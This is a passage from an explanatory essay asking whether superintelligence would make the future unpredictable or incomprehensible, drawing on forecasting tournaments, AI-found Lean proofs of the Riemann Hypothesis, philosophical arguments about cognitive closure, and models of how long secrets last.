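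The theorems apply equally to intelligent and unintelligent programs. A few lines of code that search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers can be as hard to predict as any other program, because predicting whether the search will end means settling the conjecture. If undecidability made superintelligence unknowable, it would make a great deal of ordinary software unknowable too. Undecidability also limits the superintelligence, which could not write P either.

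Chaotic systems are similar. Small measurement errors grow quickly in them, so a better forecaster gains surprisingly little. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days. AI Impacts concludes that there is a low limit on how well any intelligence can make some kinds of prediction, but that the statistics of the system's motion may still be predictable. For example, people cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but they can predict that January will probably be colder than July.

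Something similar holds for computation. *Unpredictability of AI* cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only known way to predict individual cells is to run every step, but the researchers could still predict the large-scale behaviour by ignoring small details. No general theorem about programs settles whether a world run by superintelligence would have large-scale patterns of this kind.

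### How forecasts of AI have done so far

Forecasters' record on AI covers how fast machines would improve, not what a superintelligence would decide. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, held a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the forecasts for the first 38 questions to be resolved, including four about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

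| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results came from the same wave of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. General caution about technology does not fully explain the mistake, because the forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued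 the current trend.

Other checks also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt himself and a crowd of forecasters on the website Metaculus did better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months.

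*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. A year later, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes one of the seven, the Riemann Hypothesis. The experts were therefore wrong mainly about how soon it would happen.

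Forecasters can correct for errors that mostly run in one direction, so such errors are a poor reason to think the future is unknowable. But all these forecasts were about when machines would reach a level that people had already defined, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could foresee what machines would do after passing it.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Vinge, who did most to popularize the idea of an opaque wall across the future, had been much bolder in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the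 wider window runs to 2030, and events in 2026 make it look a good deal better than the superforecasters' 1%. Vinge may turn out to have estimated the timing well.

People can now also use AI to help them forecast. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. People who want to know what a superintelligence will do may therefore ask another AI system. The contradiction argument does not rule this out, but they will have to take the system's forecast on trust unless they can check its reasoning or its record on similar questions.

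## Could people understand it if nothing were hidden?

People who failed to forecast a post-singularity world might still understand it afterwards, if they had every document in front of them.

Someone can know what a result says, and know that it is correct, without understanding why it is true. The disagreement is mostly about whether people could understand why.

### Are some ideas closed to human minds?

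The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for permanent limits on human understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. The idea comes from comparing animals. A monkey can grasp things that a rat never will, and a person can grasp things that a monkey never will. McGinn saw no reason why people, whose brains also evolved, would be free of such limits.

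His own example was consciousness. He thought that an ordinary property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain tissue by examining a brain, but neither method shows them what connects the two. A different kind of mind might find the explanation easy.

Hutter similarly notes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference is not just speed. He knows of no good argument that people are near the top of the scale, so he finds it plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than people.

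The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the animal comparison because a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. People can at least state what they do not know, so the gap between a person and a superintelligence may not resemble the gap between a monkey and a person. This weakens McGinn's argument but does not refute it, since people might understand a question and still be unable to follow the answer.

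McGinn also relied on a problem that nobody had solved. That is weak evidence of closure, because following a solution is usually easier than finding one. A better test would be to give people the explanation and let them study it for years. Nobody could run that test on consciousness in 1989 because nobody had the explanation, but a superintelligence might be able to supply one.

### The case that people can explain anything

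The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. With enough time and memory, an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, because both are universal machines. Deutsch thinks human minds became universal in a similar way and monkeys' minds did not. If so, a superintelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology. He says that to claim some of the world is beyond human explanation in any deeper way is to appeal to the supernatural.

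That last charge is unfair to McGinn, because the property he considers closed to human minds is a natural one that some other mind could explain. The computer model also proves less than Deutsch needs, because someone can carry out every step of a computation without understanding the whole. The philosopher John Searle gave an example in 1980, imagining a person who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules.

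Deutsch's argument therefore also requires that explanations can be divided into parts a person can grasp, then recombined in a form the person can keep in mind. Human science has worked this way so far. A student learns a few ideas, treats them as one idea, and builds on that. But this evidence comes only from explanations that people have found, which are the ones most likely to suit human minds.

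If people add to their memory and speed, it becomes unclear who is doing the understanding. Hutter argues that a biological brain has a bounded capacity, so if someone keeps extending it, only the artificial part keeps growing, and eventually the person is effectively one of the machines. Deutsch could reply that the extended person is still a person, and now understands. But the extension does not help anyone who refuses it, so the dispute is partly about who counts as "people".

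### Never, or not in time

Suppose a society of machine minds runs a thousand times faster than people do. Someone watching a recording of it at a comfortable speed would need a thousand days, or almost three years, to get through one day's events. In fifty years they would cover about 18 days. Even if everything on the recording were easy to follow, they would know almost nothing of what had happened after those 18 days.

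Hutter compares how an accelerating society looks to outsiders and to insiders, the minds within it. In the simpler case, the insiders and their surroundings all speed up equally. The insiders then notice no change except that the world outside slows down, and outsiders seem to them "slower (but not dumber)". To outsiders, the society moves too fast to comprehend. But no insider has become more intelligent, so the only obstacle for outsiders is the amount they have to catch up on.

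Slow motion stops helping if the insiders do become more intelligent, just as Vinge's dog could not understand a human idea at any speed. Hutter allows for an in-between case, in which intelligence has an upper limit and people are already fairly close to it. Outsiders could then replay the recordings and understand what was happening, as long as their equipment could keep up. He thinks people are probably not that close, but he cannot rule it out.

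Hutter also argues that outsiders would see only noise. An advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks random. This is true, but a compressed file on an ordinary computer also looks random until someone opens it with the right program. The argument explains why eavesdroppers would see noise, but insiders who wanted outsiders to understand could decompress the information first. Hutter even imagines them feeding it to people as fast as people could absorb it.

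But even a helpful insider could not shorten everything. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short descriptions. Kurt Gödel found similarly that in any given formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If the shortest proof of a theorem in that system would take a million years to read, no human could finish it, unless someone found a stronger system with a shorter proof. McGinn and Deutsch could both accept this, since each step of the long proof might be simple.

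A thousand people watching different parts of the recording could keep up with it between them, though none would have seen it all. Mathematicians already work this way. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs across hundreds of articles by about a hundred people, and that no referee ever read all of it.

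The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a profession built on such a backlog in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000. In the story, "metahumans" have taken over research and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists no longer make discoveries. Some decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers, some take metahuman devices apart, and others study metahuman laboratories from a distance.

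The scientists in this story do make progress, although people often remember it as a story about ideas that humans cannot grasp. In one case, experiments confirm their reading of ten-year-old genetics papers. Delay and poor translation hinder them more than limits on what humans can understand. Critics in the story also object that deciphering old results seems pointless when the metahumans already have better ones. People might therefore fail to understand a superintelligence's discoveries because nobody thinks the effort is worthwhile.

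### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. If they divide by each prime number in turn, they succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone else can check the answer with a single multiplication, 83 × 97.

The gap is much larger for proofs. If a proof has 50 steps and there are only two options at each step, someone searching blindly may have to try 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about a million billion, while someone checking the finished proof looks at 50 steps. Klainerman describes another difference, which follows from work by Alonzo Church and Turing in 1936. A program that tries every possible proof will eventually find one if it exists but may run forever if it does not, whereas checking a finished proof always ends. A great mathematician's judgement helps the search by ruling out most of the options, but checking doesn't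 require it.

Lean, the proof checker behind many of the 2026 results, uses a small core program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it, given the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The reason anyone thought of the step doesn't affect the check. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

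A proof checker can also help people understand a failure. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved in a long paper that nine different square numbers cannot form a 3 × 3 magic square, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and told him to write it in Lean, a proof checker. With AI doing most of the typing, he found that the manuscript had skipped a step. He had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but he needed to show that their values were never square numbers, which is a stronger claim. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

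The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has no value at 1. Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so Lean's zeta function has an accidental value at 1. Fukui reports that an early formal statement of the hypothesis would have been trivially false if that value had been zero. Mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes that point. Someone had to understand the hypothesis to notice the problem, but did not need a proof of it.

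### 372 results in a day

The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results had Lean certificates and that people apparently understood almost none of them yet. Klainerman complained that the results came with little explanation of their central ideas or how these built on earlier work, leaving mathematicians to work that out.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a good test because its statement is fairly simple. Imagine a puzzle in which each item gets one of several colours. Each rule links two items, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If it is possible to satisfy every rule, the solution is easy to find. Pick an item, try each colour for it, and follow the rules from there. The method breaks down if even the best colouring breaks a few rules, because one wrong link spoils everything after it. The conjecture says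 that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles in which none satisfies even 1%. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.)

Many of the complaints in Moshkovitz's first impressions, which Aaronson published, concern the writing. The paper seemed to her like the work of someone on psychedelics, with scattered claims and irrelevant citations. It also used earlier work without explaining how this was possible despite known impossibility results. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for sensible versions of the claims about one component, it assembled them from different parts of the paper. The information was already there, so a better-organized paper would have saved her the trouble.

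The other complaint is about the idea. Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a long string of bits, so that a random test of a few bits can catch most cheating. In the standard "long code", a choice among 10 colours becomes a string of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bits. The AI's proof used a strange new recursive code instead of the long code or its known shorter variant, and better writing would not make that code familiar. Moshkovitz could still say what kind of object it was and how it differed from the usual codes, and she expected to learn a lot "from the aliens".

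She also suspected there might be a more natural proof using another known code. If so, people could understand why the conjecture is true without making sense of the AI's proof. Klainerman cites the precedent of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians now learn Galois's theory and have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof.

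Researchers can use a verified result before anyone understands it. For example, they have spent years proving that certain problems are hard if the unique games conjecture is true. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* quotes the computer scientist Avi Wigderson calling the conjecture an anchor for an enormous number of approximation problems. A correct proof of the conjecture would establish that those problems are hard, even if nobody yet understood the proof.

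### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate, roughly to the square root of x. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent version that needs only school arithmetic and logarithms. For every whole number n,

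σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H)

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator can understand this claim and test it on any small number. No amount of testing would tell them why it never fails.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note that did not explain the argument. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.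 They looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas". McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Alpöge was hardly in a better position. He admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, and said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He had everything an insider could have, including access to Claude, which helped find the proof, so secrecy does not explain the gaps in his understanding.

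*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. A person reading one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 145 years to finish it.

But much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. It was about 154 times shorter than the original. Within a week, the time the same reader would need had fallen from more than a lifetime to 235 working days. The prose version was also shorter than first claimed. Alpöge had said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted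 this was a joke. It was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expected most of them to prove unnecessary too.

Someone could read every line of the proof without understanding it, and a shorter proof can be harder to follow. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Sernau also posted a "readable" edition. It has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as much code as the compact edition.

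### How far people have got

People understood the outline of the announced proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that appeared within days, divides the argument into an estimate about primes and two more familiar steps.

The estimate shows that a weighted sum over the primes never rises much above the square root of x over certain ranges of x, which can start as far out as anyone likes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line where Riemann expected the zeros to lie would make the sum swing too widely. At x = 10¹², for example, the square root is a million, but a zero with real part 0.6 would produce swings on the scale of x^0.6, or about 16 million. The estimate therefore rules out such zeros. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

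Nearly all the mystery is in the estimate, which comes from chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, produced a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from the main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation on 2 December and also left a key arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts stop somewhere in the arithmetic, but this is only weak evidence of a special obstacle there, because Holtz built on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter proof.

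On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Despite this interest, nobody had published a complete explanation for human readers as of early December.

Two weeks is very little time in mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing long accounts that filled in the details. Experts announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete in 1983, but one missing part was not finished until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages. They are still writing a second version of the whole proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Aaronson expected distilling the Riemann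 proof to take years too. So far this looks like an ordinary delay. It would start to look like a limit on human understanding if specialists with good AI tutors worked on the estimate for a decade and still could not say why it holds.

Mathematicians usually need some understanding of a proof to verify it, but here verification came first. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture shows the trouble the usual order can cause. He posted it in 2012, two leading mathematicians reported a gap in 2018, and a journal published it anyway in 2021. Mochizuki rejects the objection, most experts do not accept the proof, and nobody has put it into Lean. People disagree about whether it contains a valid argument to understand. Readers of the Riemann proof at least know that the argument they are studying is correct.

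### Should a proof have to be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the mathematicians and philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, so these AI results do not qualify. They have a point about what mathematicians usually want. But their definition does not make the Riemann Hypothesis any less certain or explain why it is true. If people adopted the definition, they would need another word for an argument that establishes a theorem beyond reasonable doubt but that nobody can explain.

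Several mathematicians have proposed rewarding people, at least with prestige, for explaining such arguments. Terence Tao, whose lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining, refereeing and publishing a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, proposed in September that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned in the past.

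These proposals address the problem that Chiang's critics raised, since a young mathematician can't build a career on explaining a machine's theorem if nobody counts it as research. Fukui calls the gap between a settled theorem and its explanation an "understanding debt", and argues that someone has to explain the theorem before the method can be used on other problems. That may be too strong, because another AI could reuse the method without any human understanding it, which would leave people further behind.

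Work on the Riemann proof began before any new system of credit existed. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. Klainerman wants universities and foundations to set up a consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools without letting companies train on their unpublished ideas. He also wants AI companies to meet enforceable standards of verification and attribution before mathematicians agree to work with them. His consortium would address access and trust more than understanding, but access affects understanding when people need an AI tutor to read a proof.

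### Why mathematics may be an easy case

Mathematics suits human readers in ways that a superintelligence's other work might not. The whole argument is on the page, so readers don't have to trust a measurement or repeat an experiment. People also invented the rules that every line must follow. A reader who doubts one step can check it without first reading the other 76,000 lines. Fukui points out that correctness in medicine or the social sciences depends on data and on the world, which no kernel can check.

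The 2026 proofs also answered questions that people had already asked. Klainerman stresses that AI had the relevant concepts and a large literature to draw on, and he doubts that it can create new frameworks. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. So these proofs hardly test McGinn's claim, which is about concepts that people cannot form. They are a much better test of whether people can cope with great length, unfamiliar combinations and bad writing.

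They also don't test the largest gaps in intelligence. Alpöge could still guide Claude towards the right approach, and Moshkovitz could judge parts of the Unique Games proof a day after she first saw it. A much more intelligent mind might choose equally valid steps that give a human reader far less idea of where they lead.

On the other hand, mathematics is unusually hard for people without training. Most people could not follow research papers in number theory even when humans wrote all of them. If a superintelligence worked out how to end a war or design a better school, ordinary people might understand the plan in an afternoon without AI help, though they would find it much harder to check that the plan would work.

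## Why would the transition be kept secret, and could the secret hold?

People could understand a superintelligence's plan for ending a war only if someone showed it to them, and whoever has the plan may have reasons to keep it secret. How long they could do so depends on what the secret is, how many people know it, and whether anyone else is likely to discover it independently.

### What can be hidden

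Suppose a lab's AI finds a way to break a widely used cipher. The lab could hide the result (that the cipher is broken), the method (how the attack works), the capability (that it has an AI able to find such attacks) or the whole project. It could also reveal one of these and hide the others. For example, some common encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. If the lab published such a pair of factors, anyone could confirm by multiplying them that the lab could break that encryption, but they wouldn't learn how.

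A result is easy to leak because it may fit in one sentence, and a project is hard to hide because people notice staff, buildings and deliveries. According to the radio station WQXR, the *Cleveland Press* reporter John Raper collected rumours in Santa Fe in March 1944 and published a story about a "forbidden city" of scientists near Los Alamos. This was the laboratory designing the atomic bomb. The people spreading the rumours knew something was there but not what it was for.

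### Shallow and deep secrets

The townspeople of Santa Fe were watching what the legal scholar David Pozen calls a shallow secret. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), he gives the example of a government agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. The secret is shallow if the public knows that the agency is withholding photographs but not what they show, and deep if the public has no idea that the agency has any such evidence. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988, mainly for disputes between private parties, and Pozen adapted it to governments.

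The difference matters because people must know that something is missing before they can ask for it, search for it, sue, or vote for someone who promises to release it.

Most real secrets fall somewhere between deep and shallow. Pozen measures depth by how many people know that a secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. He imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling several Justice Department lawyers adds few people, but they may try to stop the plot because their main duty is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. If the president then publicly threatens to remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", thousands of people can start guessing how.

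A secret's depth depends partly on how broadly one describes it, and is separate from how carefully someone guards it. Everyone knows that AI labs have unreleased models, so the secret is shallow when described in those general terms. A particular model that could do something nobody outside had thought of would be a deep secret. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, they made a deep secret shallower without disclosing the attacks.

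### Reasons to hide it

The most respectable reason for secrecy is that the information is dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or only an idea, such as making a bomb from a fission reaction. Once physicists had that idea, a well-equipped group could work out the details, and proof that someone else had built a bomb would make the effort look more worthwhile.

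Even published information can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it, because this helps attackers decide which of many possible attacks to try first. A lab that announces a weakness in one type of encryption still tells attackers where to look, even if it withholds everything else.

Withholding research can do the same. The discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference. Other work on fission also disappeared from British and American journals. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes how the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed the sudden drop in publications and warned Stalin in a letter in April 1942. By hiding the results, the Allies had made the project a shallower secret, at least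 for a reader who knew what should have been in the journals.

A government may also hide a discovery because a rival would gain from it. Bostrom points out that military research tends to leak, so a country may end up fighting its own inventions. He suggests that secrets might leak faster as a country's lead grows, perhaps so fast that no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If so, inventing faster would bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without widening the gap. The same might be true of AI systems, although a generation of AI may last months, and a one-generation lead could be decisive if the leading system is designing the next one.

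Companies have similar reasons for secrecy, since a firm that depends on a training method loses money when a competitor copies it. Trade secrets normally end when someone else invents the same thing or takes a product apart to see how it works. Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, argues that some socially important information never comes out in these ways, including the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions about people. She calls these "deep secrets", but many are fairly shallow in Pozen's terms, because people know that an AI model has training data.

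Some people also want secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Pozen notes that the assassination plot is so secret partly because it is illegal. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought access to secrets was the main source of many insiders' power. Such people would naturally treat publication as a threat to national security, and might sincerely believe it is one.

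These motives are hard to separate. A lab that withholds a dangerous method also keeps it from competitors and avoids awkward questions. Its stated reason may be true, but outsiders cannot infer that the lab would publish if the danger went away.

### An urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a stronger case for worrying about discoveries in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

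Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a bomb had only required passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone who wanted to destroy a city could then have done so.

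Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, he argues, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing harm or solve global problems that need cooperation, and a few of the world's billions of people would cause destruction even if it badly hurt them. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

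Secrecy mostly fails in Bostrom's own story, although an intelligence explosion would produce inventions, including dangerous ones, much faster, which seems a strong argument for it. His Szilard must persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the idea. If a government banned nuclear physics, groups of unemployed physicists would try to guess what the danger was, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would find it anyway. Bostrom therefore looks for protection in much stronger policing and global governance, including surveillance that could itself make tyranny easier. In his story, secrecy can delay the discovery, which is useful only if people can make use of the extra time.

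### When secrecy buys enough time

A simple model shows when keeping a weakness secret is better than publishing it. Count the months in which an attacker can use the weakness and defenders have not yet repaired it:

exposure if published = R₁ − A

exposure if kept secret = R₂ − T, or zero if T is later than R₂

where R₁ is how long repairs take when everyone can help, A is how long attackers need to turn the publication into a working attack, R₂ is how long repairs take when only a trusted few know, and T is when a hostile outsider finds the weakness independently.

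Suppose, for illustration, that R₁ is 6 months, A is 1 month and R₂ is 9 months. Publishing then leads to 5 months of exposure. Secrecy leads to none if nobody hostile finds the weakness for a year, and to 3 months if someone finds it in month 6. If they find it in month 4, secrecy leads to the same 5 months as publishing. If they find it in month 2, it leads to 7 months, and the defenders would have done better to publish.

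Nobody knows T in advance, so suppose the chance of a hostile rediscovery is the same each month. At 5% a month, the average exposure under secrecy is about 1.6 months. At 20% it is about 4.7 months, and at roughly 22% it reaches the 5 months of exposure that publishing would cause. If five rivals each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 23% a month, so secrecy would be slightly worse than publishing, even though it would be better against only one of them.

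The model treats every month of exposure as equally bad, but a published attack is available to every attacker, while a private rediscovery may help only one. This difference favours secrecy. However, people who don't know about a weakness cannot take their own precautions, such as moving sensitive records offline. A rival who finds the weakness may also be friendly. The comparison is therefore more useful than the numbers, because it requires anyone asking for secrecy to say what repairs they are making and when they expect to finish.

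If no repair is possible, R₁ and R₂ are both infinite. Publishing starts the danger almost at once, and secrecy can only postpone it. Each year of delay may be very valuable, which in one way strengthens the case for secrecy, but it never becomes safe to publish. With a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, a secret has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. Bostrom allows that a later protective technology might close such a vulnerability. Without one, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless people lose the ability to exploit it.

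Many weaknesses can only be partly repaired. If a cipher fails, engineers can replace it, but someone who has been storing encrypted messages for years will still be able to read the old ones.

### How long before someone talks?

Rediscovery is one way for a secret to end. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate another, the chance that an insider gives it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, puts the probability that a secret has come out after t years at

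L = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of people who know, p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, and φ is the resulting rate of exposure for the group.

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that whistleblowers had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He counted 30,000 people over six years for the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He counted 6,700 people over 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and 500 people over six years for bad forensic science at the FBI. His lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million per person per year, and his highest was about 60 times that.

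Grimes used the lowest estimate of how likely each person is to leak a secret. At that rate, a secret has less than a 5% chance of coming out within five years if no more than about 2,521 people know it. The limit is about 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century.

The published paper wrongly showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling for groups that shrink as members die, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In the paper's *Reader Comments*, an exchange between mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) includes the complaint that, without the flawed equations, only a standard probability curve with unsupportable numbers was left. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, so that the curve can only rise. For a one-off event that needs no upkeep, the corrected limit for ten years of secrecy is about 1,328 people with an average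 age of 40. The figures for groups of constant size did not change.

The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Since φ can never exceed 1, a secret known to all eight billion people on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that all three scandals came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not, so the sample may make secrets look more fragile than they are. Grimes also used an institution's payroll in place of the number of people who knew. For a faked Moon landing, he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, whereas Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been in a position to reveal it. For the three scandals, the same shortcut makes p too low, so the errors bias the results in different directions and it is hard to say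 what their net effect is.

Hagen's best point is that a secret can leak without being exposed. The AT&T technician Mark Klein revealed in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data, and two NSA employees also tried to raise the alarm before Snowden, but none of them had proof as damning as Snowden's. In the Tuskegee case, the study's results were in medical journals all along, and when a group including a health service employee sent an editorial to two major newspapers, nothing happened. A leak about superintelligence might also fail, because people would already have heard many false claims about it.

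### Three secrets and what ended them

The atomic bomb project is usually cited as proof that a huge secret can hold. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that it had 125,310 employees at its peak and that roughly half a million people, about one American in 250, worked on it during the war. If all 125,310 had known its purpose for three years, Grimes's formula would give a 70% chance of exposure. But most did not know, because the army divided the work so that people learned only what their own jobs required.

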